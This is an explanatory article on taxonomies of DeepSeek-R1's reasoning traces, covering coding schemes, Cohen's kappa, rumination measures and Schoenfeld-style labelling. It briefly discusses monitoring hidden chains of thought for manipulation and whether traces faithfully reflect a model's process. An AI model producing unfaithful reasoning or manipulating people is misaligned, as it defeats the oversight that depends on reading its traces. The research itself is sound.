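# Taxonomies of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning built from its open traces

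## What DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces are and how researchers code them

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose complete traces anyone could read, and researchers soon began to divide those traces into named stages and step types, such as defining the problem, reaching a first answer, reconsidering it, and checking it. They hope to learn from these taxonomies how such models reach their answers and which parts of their reasoning are wasted.

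*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the best-known taxonomy, reprints R1's trace for a grade-school problem: a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white; how many bolts is that in all? R1 restates the problem, writes that it is "not super confident with these kinds of problems", works out that half of 2 is 1, and gets 3. It then writes, "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here," and gets 3 again. It considers whether "half that much" could refer to something else, rereads the question and gets 3 a third time. Next it tries reading the phrase as half of the total, rejects this because of the sentence structure, and gets 3 a fourth time. After this fourth answer, R1 writes that it is confident, closes the trace and gives the user a short, tidy solution.

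R1 writes its reasoning trace and its answer in one continuous run of text, with a pair of tags marking off the trace. The software developer Armin Ronacher says of reasoning traces in general that "they really are just text". R1 generates each word fragment from the text before it, so the trace is part of the input for the answer.

### Why R1's openness mattered

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a successful reasoning model, four months before R1. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary language model at the time, solved 12%. Apart from a few showcase examples, OpenAI hid o1's traces and showed users a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the raw traces for signs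 of problems such as manipulation. OpenAI argued that this monitoring would work only if it did not train the traces to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users unpoliced reasoning directly.

DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights (the numbers that define the model) under the permissive MIT licence and allowed anyone to use the model's outputs, even to train other models (DeepSeek, 2025). It also released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs. Researchers could collect traces cheaply, since a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each cost about $11 at the launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens. Anyone with enough hardware could also run the model themselves, stop it in the middle of a trace, change a sentence and let it continue, or examine its internal activity. DeepSeek did not publish the training data,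 as Marjanović and colleagues point out, and this makes it harder to tell where a given pattern in the traces came from.

Leading closed models still do not show their raw traces. In November 2026, *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, stated that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's equivalent page, *Reasoning models*, described much the same policy in June 2026. Summaries are poor material for building taxonomies because they can easily omit the false starts and repeated checks that a taxonomy is supposed to count, even when they keep the key ideas. The published taxonomies are therefore based mainly on R1 and other open-weight models.

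### How DeepSeek made the traces

To build R1, DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model, by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), which produced an experimental model called R1-Zero. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero attempted each problem in mathematics, coding or logic 16 times, and a program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer and kept the reasoning between the tags. The program did not assess the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company gathered thousands of prompts, kept R1-Zero traces that were readable and ended correctly, and edited them. It then trained the base model to imitate the edited traces (supervised training) and applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The resulting model generated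 a much larger set of traces, from which DeepSeek kept about 600,000 after removing wrong and messy ones. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, started again from V3-Base, and trained it on the combined set. It completed R1 with a last round of reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The editing matters to anyone who wants to classify R1's traces. DeepSeek describes it in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more traces in the same style and people checked its output. DeepSeek preferred traces that start by understanding the problem and go on to detailed reasoning with reflection and verification. It also preferred the first person, saying that users find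 it more engaging. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the "vivid reasoning patterns" primarily reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and that users may trust them more than they should.

So a researcher who reports that R1's traces start by restating the problem and later turn to checking is describing, at least in part, what DeepSeek selected for. Marjanović and colleagues give a similar warning about comparisons with human reasoning. The hesitant, chatty voice of the robe trace is partly a product decision, but selection does not explain everything, because R1-Zero was already reconsidering its work before any of this editing.

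### The steps of a coding study

Social scientists code a text by assigning labels to its parts according to fixed rules. Psychologists have long used coding in think-aloud studies, where a participant says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem and the experimenters code the transcript to infer the steps that led to the solution. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of both cognitive psychology and AI, used the think-aloud method to study chess, and think-aloud data informed their General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human reasoning.

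The method later fell out of favour in cognitive science, largely because it took so much labour. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that classic studies often had only one or a few participants because coding took so much training and time. They recorded people talking through an arithmetic puzzle, and two of the researchers each coded the same 50 recordings by hand, taking an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes per researcher. At that rate, one person would have needed 816 hours to code all 4,947 recordings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, coded them all in under two hours for $74. Using a model reduced accuracy somewhat, since all seven language models the researchers tried agreed with the human coders less well than the humans agreed with each other.

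Research on R1 uses this method, except that the transcript already exists as text. Researchers usually start by choosing problems. Marjanović and colleagues coded 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions with possibly misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences, and requests for harmful information. The choice of problems limits what a taxonomy can contain, since traces about algebra, for example, reveal little about how a model weighs up a suspicious request.

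Researchers next divide each trace into segments, the units that receive labels. A segment may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole cycle of reasoning that ends in an answer. R1 puts line breaks in its traces, but Marjanović and colleagues found that the breaks do not consistently match separate units of thought. The choice of segment affects every later count. R1's first re-check of the robe problem is one segment for a researcher who counts cycles and seven for one who counts sentences, so two studies could report quite different amounts of checking in the same text.

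The researchers then write a coding scheme, or codebook, which is a set of defined labels with rules and usually examples for applying them. They may borrow the labels from a theory of human problem solving or derive them from patterns that recur in the traces. Marjanović and colleagues did the latter and arrived at four stages that run from problem definition to final decision. The codebook also needs rules for ambiguous cases. In the robe trace, for example, R1 writes "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3." Without a rule, an annotator could defend labeling this sentence a calculation, because it states a sum, or a check, because R1 had already done that sum.

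An annotator, human or machine, then labels the traces. Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o their rules and some examples that people had labelled, had it label the traces, and inspected the results. Inspection should catch gross errors, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than agreement between two annotators who label the same segments independently, because a reader who has already seen a plausible label may simply accept it. Once the researchers trust the labels, they can examine how long each stage lasts, which transitions (moves from one label to the next) are common, and whether any pattern goes with correct answers.

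### Cohen's kappa

When two annotators have labelled the same segments, the obvious measure is the share on which they agree. It can mislead badly, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences as either "verify" or "other". Each uses "verify" half the time, and they agree on 80 sentences. If they chose labels independently, both would say "verify" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the sentences and both would say "other" for another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the annotators achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

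A value of 0.6 is near the boundary between "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "good" (0.61 to 0.80) on a common rule of thumb. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on the statistic, reproduces this rule and warns that it is only a guide. The sample of 100 sentences is also rather small. The formula in the notes gives a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.76, which runs from near the bottom of "moderate" to near the top of "good".

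Kappa also depends on how common a label is. If each annotator uses "verify" for only 20 of the 100 sentences and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa drops to 0.375. If one annotator labels every sentence "other" while the second uses "verify" for 20, they again agree on 80 sentences, but kappa is 0. This matters for reasoning traces because some of the most interesting steps, such as abandoning an approach, may be rare.

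The number of labels also affects kappa. In one example from the University of York, a health visitor and a family doctor rated patients' health on a four-point scale with a kappa of 0.13. Merging the four categories into two raised it to 0.31. Kappas for a scheme with three broad labels and one with fifteen narrow labels are therefore not directly comparable. Kappa also doesn't measure disagreement about segment boundaries, because it assumes that both annotators labelled the same units.

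### Consistency, fit and reality

Even a very high kappa shows only that annotators can apply a taxonomy's labels consistently. If a codebook counted every sentence beginning with "Wait" as verification, any two careful annotators would agree perfectly, whether or not those sentences verified anything.

Labels that fit R1's traces may not fit those of other models. The "Wait" rule might work well on R1 but fail on a model that rechecks its sums without saying so. A scheme that depends on R1's conversational habits is especially likely to have this problem, because DeepSeek's editing encouraged those habits and another company may have wanted different ones. Researchers need to test the labels on new models and new kinds of task, since labelling R1's traces more carefully can't show whether the labels work elsewhere.

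It is harder to find out whether a label names a real process. When R1 writes that it is checking its answer, the check may affect its final answer, or that answer may already be settled. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1 by using its hidden trace to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Labels alone cannot show that a trace is faithful, because annotators see only the text. Researchers can get better evidence by altering or removing a step and checking whether the answer changes. A low kappa does not rule out a real process either, since a model's computation might change sharply at some point in a trace while annotators disagree over what to call the change because the codebook describes it badly.

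## Reading the traces by hand: the four-stage scheme

Marjanović and colleagues published their four-stage scheme in April 2025 and a revised version of the study in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### The four stages

| Stage | What R1 does | Typical wording | Number per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Restates the task and what the answer must be, without yet working towards it | "I need to find ..." | One |
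| Bloom cycle | Breaks the problem into parts and works through them to an interim answer | "Hm, let me verify that..." (at the end) | One |
| Reconstruction cycle | Reconsiders an assumption, looks for an error or tries a new approach | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Is there another way to interpret this?" | Any number, or none |
| Final decision | Commits to an answer | "I think I'm confident now..." | One |

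The bloom cycle is named for the way R1 expands the problem into subproblems, which typically makes it the longest cycle. Under the rules, it must reach an answer, but a reconstruction cycle need not. Either kind of cycle can end with a remark about confidence, such as "That sounds right" or "That doesn't make sense". A new stage can begin in the middle of a paragraph.

The robe trace fits the scheme easily. R1's restatement of the question is the problem definition, and the bloom cycle runs from there until R1 first answers 3. "Wait", "But, hold on" and "Alternatively" then start three reconstruction cycles, and the final decision begins at "I think I'm confident now."

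### The round-table problem

R1 never reaches a different answer to the robe problem, so the only harm in its rechecking is the extra length. Marjanović and colleagues use a harder problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics questions, to show what happens when later cycles contradict the first. Eight people sit at a round table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. How many seatings are there, if rotations count as the same seating?

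In the bloom cycle, R1 treats the trio as a single block, which leaves six things to arrange (the block and the five other people). There are (n − 1)! ways to arrange n things around a table, so six things give 5! = 120 arrangements. The trio can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct answer, 120 × 6 = 720. R1 then writes, "But is that all? Let me check."

In cycle 2, R1 tries another method. It fixes Pierre's seat, so that rotations no longer matter, and gets 2 × 5! = 240. This counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the trio. R1 leaves out the 240 with Pierre at the left end and the 240 with him at the right end, which would bring the total back to 720. It then writes that 240 conflicts with 720 and raises the question of which is correct.

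By cycle 13 R1 has still not settled on an answer. It considers fixing other people's seats, gets 240 again, and returns to the question of which answer is correct. In cycle 18 it starts guessing at a formula but gives up almost immediately ("Wait, perhaps not"). In cycle 20 it goes back to fixing Pierre's seat, again assumes that Rosa and Thomas must sit on either side of him, and gets 2 × 2 × 120 = 480. It seems to have counted the two orders of Rosa and Thomas twice.

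### Re-blooms, rumination and abandonment

Marjanović and colleagues use traces like this one to distinguish three behaviours in reconstruction cycles. In a re-bloom, R1 breaks the problem down in a new way and follows that approach to an answer, as in cycle 2. These cycles tend to be long. In rumination, named after the way cows re-chew food they have swallowed, R1 briefly re-examines something it has already checked, as in cycle 13. In abandonment, R1 starts a new approach and drops it before reaching an answer, as in cycle 18.

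The study's clearest case of rumination is R1's response to a grade-school problem in which Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, Windows forces a restart that takes 20 minutes, and Carla then has to "restart the download from the beginning". R1 adds 40 minutes for the lost portion, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and correctly gets 160. It then spends several cycles on whether Carla has to start again, reaching 160 each time. It considers what the answer would be if the problem had said "resume", rereads the sentence, and checks whether the download might have continued during the restart.

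Other cases are harder to classify. Marjanović and colleagues call cycle 20 of the round-table trace a re-bloom, although R1 starts it from the same fixed seat as cycle 2. If a re-bloom requires a new way of breaking down the problem, cycle 20 could just as well be rumination with an arithmetic error. In the last recheck of the robe trace, R1 asks whether "half that much" could mean half of the total. On that reading, the white fibre would equal the blue, and the answer would be 4. R1 rejects the reading because of the sentence structure, without working it out. The study presents the trace as an example of rumination, but in this cycle R1 introduces a new idea and drops it, which also fits the description of abandonment.

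These borderline cases matter less because the study does not count the three behaviours. Marjanović and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark only the four stages and the phrases that open a reconsideration or express confidence. They base their claim that re-blooms are more common early in a trace on their own reading and on the lengths of the cycles.

### Coding the 400 traces

The sample covered four tasks. The mathematics task consisted of problems like the two above. In the context task, R1 answered factual questions, each with a passage that was correct, false or irrelevant. One false passage places the Arctic Circle at Oslo. The language task included confusing sentences and simple control sentences, and the safety task consisted of the requests for harmful information.

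GPT-4o received three hand-labelled traces as examples, along with the rules. At least one came from the same task as the trace to be coded, and at least one came from a grade-school mathematics problem. GPT-4o had to insert tags at the stage boundaries and leave the text otherwise unchanged. The researchers who inspected its work do not report how often they disagreed with it or with one another.

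The instructions also told GPT-4o to expect "only one" problem definition, "only one" bloom cycle and "only one" final decision. This weakens one of the study's main findings, that R1's traces follow a consistent structure. An annotator with these instructions will tend to find one of each, even in a trace where R1 restates the problem halfway through or works on two approaches side by side before answering. The order is also partly fixed, since the bloom cycle is by definition the first cycle. A trace with no reconsideration could still show that the scheme doesn't fit, and the revised study found such traces from another model, gpt-oss.

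The instructions did not fix the number of reconstruction cycles or the length of any stage, so the findings about those are more informative.

### How long the stages and cycles last

R1 wrote much longer traces for the mathematics and language tasks than for the context and safety tasks. The opening problem definition and the final decision each stayed about the same length across all four tasks. The bloom cycle was shorter in the context task, but most of the variation between tasks came from reconstruction. So when a trace is long, it is usually because R1 spent a long time going back over an answer it already had.

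Marjanović and colleagues also measured how cycle length varied with position in the trace. The bloom cycle was the longest on average in three of the four tasks, and later cycles tended to get shorter. Part of this decline is to be expected, because R1 has to work out in the bloom cycle that half of 2 is 1 but can simply repeat the result when it rechecks the sum. The bloom cycle also includes any false starts, since it lasts until the first complete answer.

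The exception was the context task, where R1 often answered quickly and then deliberated at length. The researchers attribute this to the irrelevant passages, which led R1 to speculate about what the user wanted. In their separate analysis of the same kind of question, R1's responses averaged 199 tokens with a correct passage, 219 with a false one and 1,311 with an irrelevant one.

Cycle length declined unevenly. In the mathematics traces, a longer cycle appeared about every five reconstructions on average, and Marjanović and colleagues link these longer cycles to re-blooms. They add that questions varied a lot and that individual traces did not follow a five-cycle rhythm. In their account, long reconstructions are most common just after the bloom cycle and recur occasionally later.

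The later peaks may be misleading. Only traces with at least 20 reconstruction cycles contribute to the average length of cycle 20, and those traces probably come from unusually difficult problems. With only 100 mathematics traces, one or two very long cycles could produce a peak. The evidence is stronger for a long first cycle followed by shorter ones than for a periodic return of long cycles.

### Two measures of rumination

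To measure rumination across many traces, Marjanović and colleagues used word counts instead of labels. They define the rumination rate as the frequency of redundant reconsiderations in a trace and estimate it in two ways.

One is the 5-gram repetition rate, the proportion of 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words) in a text that are repeated. The sentence "2 plus 1 is 3 so 2 plus 1 is 3" has 11 words and therefore seven 5-grams, one starting at each of the first seven words. The last 5-gram, "2 plus 1 is 3", is the same as the first. The rate is 1/7, or about 14%, if only the later copy counts as a repeat, and 2/7, or about 29%, if both copies count. The study's one-line definition allows either reading, but the choice does not affect comparisons within the study as long as the researchers used the same one throughout.

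The other measure is normalised word entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary and low when it uses a few words again and again. For a text T with N words,

H_norm(T) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N, where p(w) = c(w) / N.

The sum runs over every different word w in the text, and c(w) is the number of times w occurs. The top of the fraction is the ordinary entropy of the text in bits. The bottom is the highest entropy N words could have, which occurs when they are all different. A text with no repeated words therefore scores 1, and lower scores are supposed to indicate more rumination.

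"2 plus 1 is 3" scores 1, because its five words are all different. In the 11-word sentence, five words occur twice each and "so" occurs once. Its entropy is 5 × (2/11) × log₂(11/2) + (1/11) × log₂ 11, or about 2.55 bits. The maximum for 11 words is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, so the score is 0.74.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. In the robe trace, R1's first recheck repeats the whole calculation in new words. The only 5-gram it shares with the earlier text is "half that much white fiber", which comes from the question. In the next cycle, R1 rereads the question and copies its 14-word opening sentence, which adds ten repeated 5-grams. The last recheck repeats R1's own reasoning word for word ("white is half of that, so 1. Total is 3"), which adds six more. So in this trace the repetition rate reflects quotation of the question more than repeated reasoning, and it almost entirely misses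 one of the three rechecks. In algebra, the rate would probably rise whenever R1 carried a long expression from one line to the next, which is a normal part of solving a problem.

### Does rumination grow with difficulty?

Marjanović and colleagues report that on harder mathematics problems R1's 5-gram repetition rate rises and its normalised entropy falls. They conclude that rumination increases with difficulty. But both measures also depend on text length, and harder problems tend to produce longer traces. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that visual puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from R1 and several other open models, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

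Length alone tends to raise the repetition rate. The first five words of a trace can't repeat anything, while a 5-gram 8,000 words in could match a phrase anywhere in the text before it. Even a writer with no tendency to revisit the same ideas will reuse more phrases in a long text than in a short one.

Normalised entropy still depends on the length of a trace. The formula divides entropy by log₂ N, which the researchers describe as a way to account for differences in length. But log₂ N is the entropy of a text in which every word is different, and English texts thousands of words long repeat many words. Suppose a trace has an entropy of 8 bits at 1,000 words and still has 8 bits at 8,000 words, because R1 goes on using the same words in the same proportions. Its score falls from 0.80 to 0.62, although its choice of words has not changed.

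In real text the entropy would rise a little as new words appeared, but more slowly than the logarithm of the text's length. In *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024) studied six collections of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish, each with more than a billion words. Vocabulary grew roughly as the length of the text raised to a power between 0.53 and 0.61, so doubling the text enlarged the vocabulary by only about half. They also showed that for very large vocabularies of size V, entropy is approximately ½ ln V + ln ln V. Together, these results imply that entropy divided by the logarithm of length should fall slowly towards about 0.3. A single trace is far too short for that figure to apply, but its score should still fall as the text gets longer, starting from 1 for a short text with no repeated words.

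Length can even reverse a comparison. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) pooled the news summaries written by each of six language models and measured how far a standard compression program could shrink them, since repetitive text shrinks more. StableLM wrote the longest summaries and appeared to be the most repetitive, with a compression ratio of 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. After the researchers cut all the summaries for each article to the length of the shortest, StableLM's ratio was 2.39 and Llama-2's was 2.96. They also found that every score based on the share of distinct words or word sequences, as the 5-gram rate is, correlated strongly with length. They caution that such scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ.

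Marjanović and colleagues report one result that is good evidence that something besides length affects the measures. Across their four tasks, the rumination rate did not simply follow the length of the traces or the time spent in reconstruction. If length were all that mattered, the tasks with the longest traces should have had the highest rates. But the tasks cover quite different subjects, and they also differ in vocabulary and in how much there is to quote. The result therefore does not rule out that length distorts the measures within mathematics, where the claim about difficulty was made.

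The claim may well be true, but the published trend is not strong evidence for it. R1 would probably show much the same trend if it wrote more on hard problems but repeated itself no more often per page.

A better test would compare traces of similar length. Wang examined a different question, whether wrong answers come with more repetition, using traces from R1 and five other open models and adjusting for length, model and problem. On questions about logical relations, traces that ended in a wrong answer had a 5-gram repetition rate 7.4 percentage points higher than those that ended in a right one. Each model got only five to eight of these questions wrong, so the estimate rests on few errors. On the visual puzzles, the clearest difference was in hedging: wrong traces had 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. *Know When to Stop* (2026) took a simpler approach, grouping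 960 traces from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, by word count. Within groups of similar length, wrong traces contained more recalculated numbers and more self-contradictions. Repetition and related habits can therefore help identify wrong answers even among traces of similar length.

Neither study tests whether rumination grows with difficulty, and Wang's method would have to be changed to do so, because adjusting for the individual problem also removes the effect of its difficulty. Three alternatives would be more informative than the raw trend. Researchers could compare easy and hard problems whose traces happened to be equally long. They could also cut every trace to the same number of words, but that would discard the ends of the long traces, where rumination is likely to be worst. Measuring repetition within a moving window of, say, 500 words would keep the whole trace, though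 it would miss a point that R1 came back to after 2,000 words.

### What close reading can show

The study's best evidence is the traces themselves. In the round-table trace, R1 reaches a correct answer, doubts it, and then produces two wrong ones. It reconsiders the problem about 20 times, but in cycle 20 it still assumes that Pierre must sit in the middle, the same mistake that would explain the 240 in cycle 2. An annotator who only counted reconstruction cycles would see a lot of checking but miss that R1 had failed to check the assumption that mattered.

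Reading the traces also led Marjanović and colleagues to doubt that R1's cycles work like self-consistency, a technique in which a model solves a problem several times independently and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency relies on varied attempts, whereas R1's attempts within a trace are often near-copies of one another. In the round-table excerpt, the bloom cycle gives 720, cycles 2 and 13 give 240, and cycle 20 gives 480, so a vote among those four would pick 240, which is wrong. The researchers say it is unclear what determines how many cycles R1 writes, or which answer it gives when their results differ.

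They are similarly doubtful about R1's expressions of confidence. In the robe trace, R1 writes "That seems straightforward" and then immediately "But, hold on, let me think again." If the first remark reflected a state that controlled whether R1 kept checking, we would expect R1 to stop there. A few such examples show that confident phrases do not reliably end the checking. Showing that the phrases have no relation to it would require comparing how often R1 stops after a confident remark with how often it stops elsewhere.

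The same limit applies to most of what the study says about individual cycles. The researchers chose their example traces for being striking, so readers can tell that a behaviour such as abandonment occurs, but not whether it happens in 5% of traces or 80%. Marjanović and colleagues call the project a set of initial investigations and acknowledge that some of their analyses are qualitative and rely on relatively few samples, partly because of the cost of querying R1. They also warn that the amount of data could affect the statistical significance of their results, though they do not expect major qualitative differences at a larger scale. That expectation seems reasonable for the broad pattern of a first solution followed by repeated reconsideration, which is obvious in almost any long R1 trace, but more doubtful for details such as the periodic long cycles.

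### Reuse in ReTrace

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses the four stages in a tool that turns R1's traces into interactive diagrams for people who do not want to read thousands of words of raw text. It gives the stages plainer names, calling the bloom cycle "Initial Solution & Exploration" and grouping the reconstruction cycles as "Iterative Refinement & Verification". It also divides the stages into 12 smaller steps, including "First Answer", "Try Alternative" and "Abandonment". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labels and summarizes each part of a trace, and users can click a summary to see the original text.

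In a study, 18 participants rated the workload lower with one of the two diagrams than with raw text (a median of 12.5 against 20.5). They also wrote somewhat better summaries of R1's strategy with either diagram. The diagrams didn't make them better at judging whether R1's answer was correct, because the problems were easy and nearly everyone judged correctly in every condition. Their estimates of how much of a trace was verification were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 points with the diagrams, but the diagrams displayed this share.

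One question gave a passage of history and asked how many years passed between the expiry of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. The tool classified 88.3% of the steps in R1's trace as refinement or verification. The share was 65.3% for a simple sum about selling hair clips and 45.5% for a logic puzzle, where finding a first answer takes more work. One participant said that R1 had already solved all three problems by the end of the second stage.

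These percentages depend on labels that nobody has tested thoroughly. Felder and colleagues describe the taxonomy as "validated", but in the original study the validation consisted of researchers inspecting GPT-4o's output, and that study did not include the 12 smaller steps. The tool also splits traces at line breaks, which Marjanović and colleagues found to be unreliable boundaries. In the sample trace that Felder and colleagues print, R1 works out that a girl needs another $5 for a wallet and then rechecks the sum. Gemini labels three of these passages "Correction", which the tool's own table defines as fixing an assumption or a calculation. R1 fixes nothing in them, so "Re-examine", defined as rechecking earlier work without progress, would have been the better label.

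## Applying theories of human problem solving to the traces

Marjanović and colleagues derived their four stages from R1's own traces. Other researchers have searched the traces for categories that psychologists and educators had already devised for people. These categories depend less on R1's particular habits, but researchers who start with a theory risk reading its categories into the traces.

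### Schoenfeld's episodes

The two largest efforts to code traces as mathematical problem solving are based on a theory by Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education. His *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (1981) proposed a framework for analysing recordings of people working on a problem and describing how their "managerial" decisions affect whether they succeed. An episode is a stretch of work with one function. The original list had six types: reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying.

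In *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), Schoenfeld graphs problem-solving attempts, with the six activities on the vertical axis and minutes on the horizontal axis. One graph shows a pair of students who read an unfamiliar problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it for the full twenty minutes, despite clear evidence that it wasn't working. Afterwards they couldn't say how the approach would have helped. Another shows a mathematician who had fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students, but who spent more than half the time making sense of the problem, dropped unproductive leads, and solved it. In Schoenfeld's collection of more than a hundred videotapes, roughly 60% of attempts were like the pair's. The theory therefore holds that people often fail because they manage their knowledge badly, not because they lack it.

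Schoenfeld used small triangles on the graph to mark the mathematician's comments on progress, such as "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here". Researchers who code model traces have made such comments a seventh category, Monitor. The examples below come from the first study to apply the episodes to R1.

| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question | "The question asks us to find the value of x ..." |
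| Analyze | Recalls a theory or deduces a relationship | "According to the Pythagorean theorem ..." |
| Plan | Announces the next step | "Next, we will differentiate both sides of the equation ..." |
| Implement | Carries out the step | "Substituting x = 3 into the equation, we get ..." |
| Explore | Suggests an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try substituting different values for x ..." |
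| Verify | Judges whether a result is right | "Let me double-check my calculations ..." |
| Monitor | Pauses or hesitates, with little content | "But wait, hold on." |

These labels apply to single sentences, whereas Schoenfeld's episodes could last for minutes. A sentence labelled Plan may be the only planning for pages.

### R1 on the SAT

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, collected R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. They labelled 38 of the responses by hand, two for each of the 19 skills the test covers, containing 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences in total. Two of the researchers each tested a draft labelling guidebook on five responses and clarified it where needed. Three trained annotators then labelled the rest of the 38.

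The guidebook resolves some of the ambiguities in coding these traces. For example, "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3" in the robe trace counts as Verify because of the words "is indeed". Other rulings are harder to reconcile. The definition of Analyze excludes concrete calculation, yet a list of tricky cases assigns a sentence that computes the slope of a line to Analyze because it doesn't carry out a predefined procedure of several steps. "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" is also Analyze, because it is a small check within other work.

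Li and colleagues found that sentence labels alone were not enough, because R1 often plans how it will check an answer, and such a sentence is both planning and part of a verification. They therefore also gave every paragraph one of three broad labels, General (the main attempt at a solution), Explore (a departure from it) or Verify (checking). A plan for a check is then labelled as a Plan sentence in a Verify paragraph.

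An invented trace of ten sentences shows how the two levels work. The problem is to find how many miles a $15 taxi ride covered if the fare is $3 plus $2 a mile.

| | Sentence | Sentence label | Paragraph label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question asks how many miles the ride was. | Read | General |
| 2 | The fare is a linear function of the distance. | Analyze | General |
| 3 | First, I'll take off the fixed charge. | Plan | General |
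| 4 | 15 − 3 = 12. | Implement | General |
| 5 | 12 / 2 = 6. | Implement | General |
| 6 | Hmm, wait. | Monitor | Verify |
| 7 | Let me double-check the 6. | Verify | Verify |
| 8 | I need to work out the fare for 6 miles. | Plan | Verify |
| 9 | 6 × 2 + 3 = 15. | Implement | Verify |
| 10 | That matches, so 6 is correct. | Verify | Verify |

Sentence 8 is the planning during verification. Without the paragraph label, it would look just like sentence 3.

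A transition matrix records how often each label follows each other label. Ten sentences give nine transitions:

| From / to | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Verify | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyze | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Implement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verify | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Nothing leads to Read, and Explore does not occur.) Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimated probability. In this trace, Plan leads to Implement with probability 2/2 = 1, and Implement leads to another Implement, to Verify or to Monitor with probability 1/3 each. The matrix records only single steps, so it does not show that one move from Plan to Implement belongs to the solution and the other to the check.

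In the matrix for the 38 SAT responses, the strongest links between different labels were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement and from Explore to Analyze. Li and colleagues interpret this as strong alignment with human behaviour, but they do not compare the matrix with one from people. Their labelling rules also produce part of the pattern. They define a Plan sentence as one that comes before the execution of a step, so Implement will usually follow. Only a sentence like "Maybe we can try ..." counts as Explore. When R1 then tries the idea, its sentences get other labels, such as Analyze or Implement, so long runs of Explore are unlikely.

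The rules for labeling paragraphs also determine some of the order of the labels. Annotators are instructed to expect General paragraphs only in the initial attempt and to label later paragraphs as Explore or Verify. In the four-stage study, GPT-4o was instructed to expect one bloom cycle and then reconstructions, which had much the same effect.

### ThinkARM and the course of a trace

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same university, applied the episodes on a much larger scale. The researchers gave 15 models the same 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and the 1,500 responses contained 410,991 sentences. They labelled every response to nine of the problems by hand (7,067 sentences) and tested four language models against those labels. GPT-5's labels matched theirs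 most closely, so they used it to label the full set. They gave it each response in batches, along with the guidebook, the question and the earlier labels, and required it to justify every label. The researchers call this system ThinkARM.

Full reasoning traces were available for only seven of the 15 models. Of the other eight, five were ordinary models without a separate trace, and three were reasoning models whose developers hid the traces. ThinkARM covers only the visible responses of these eight.

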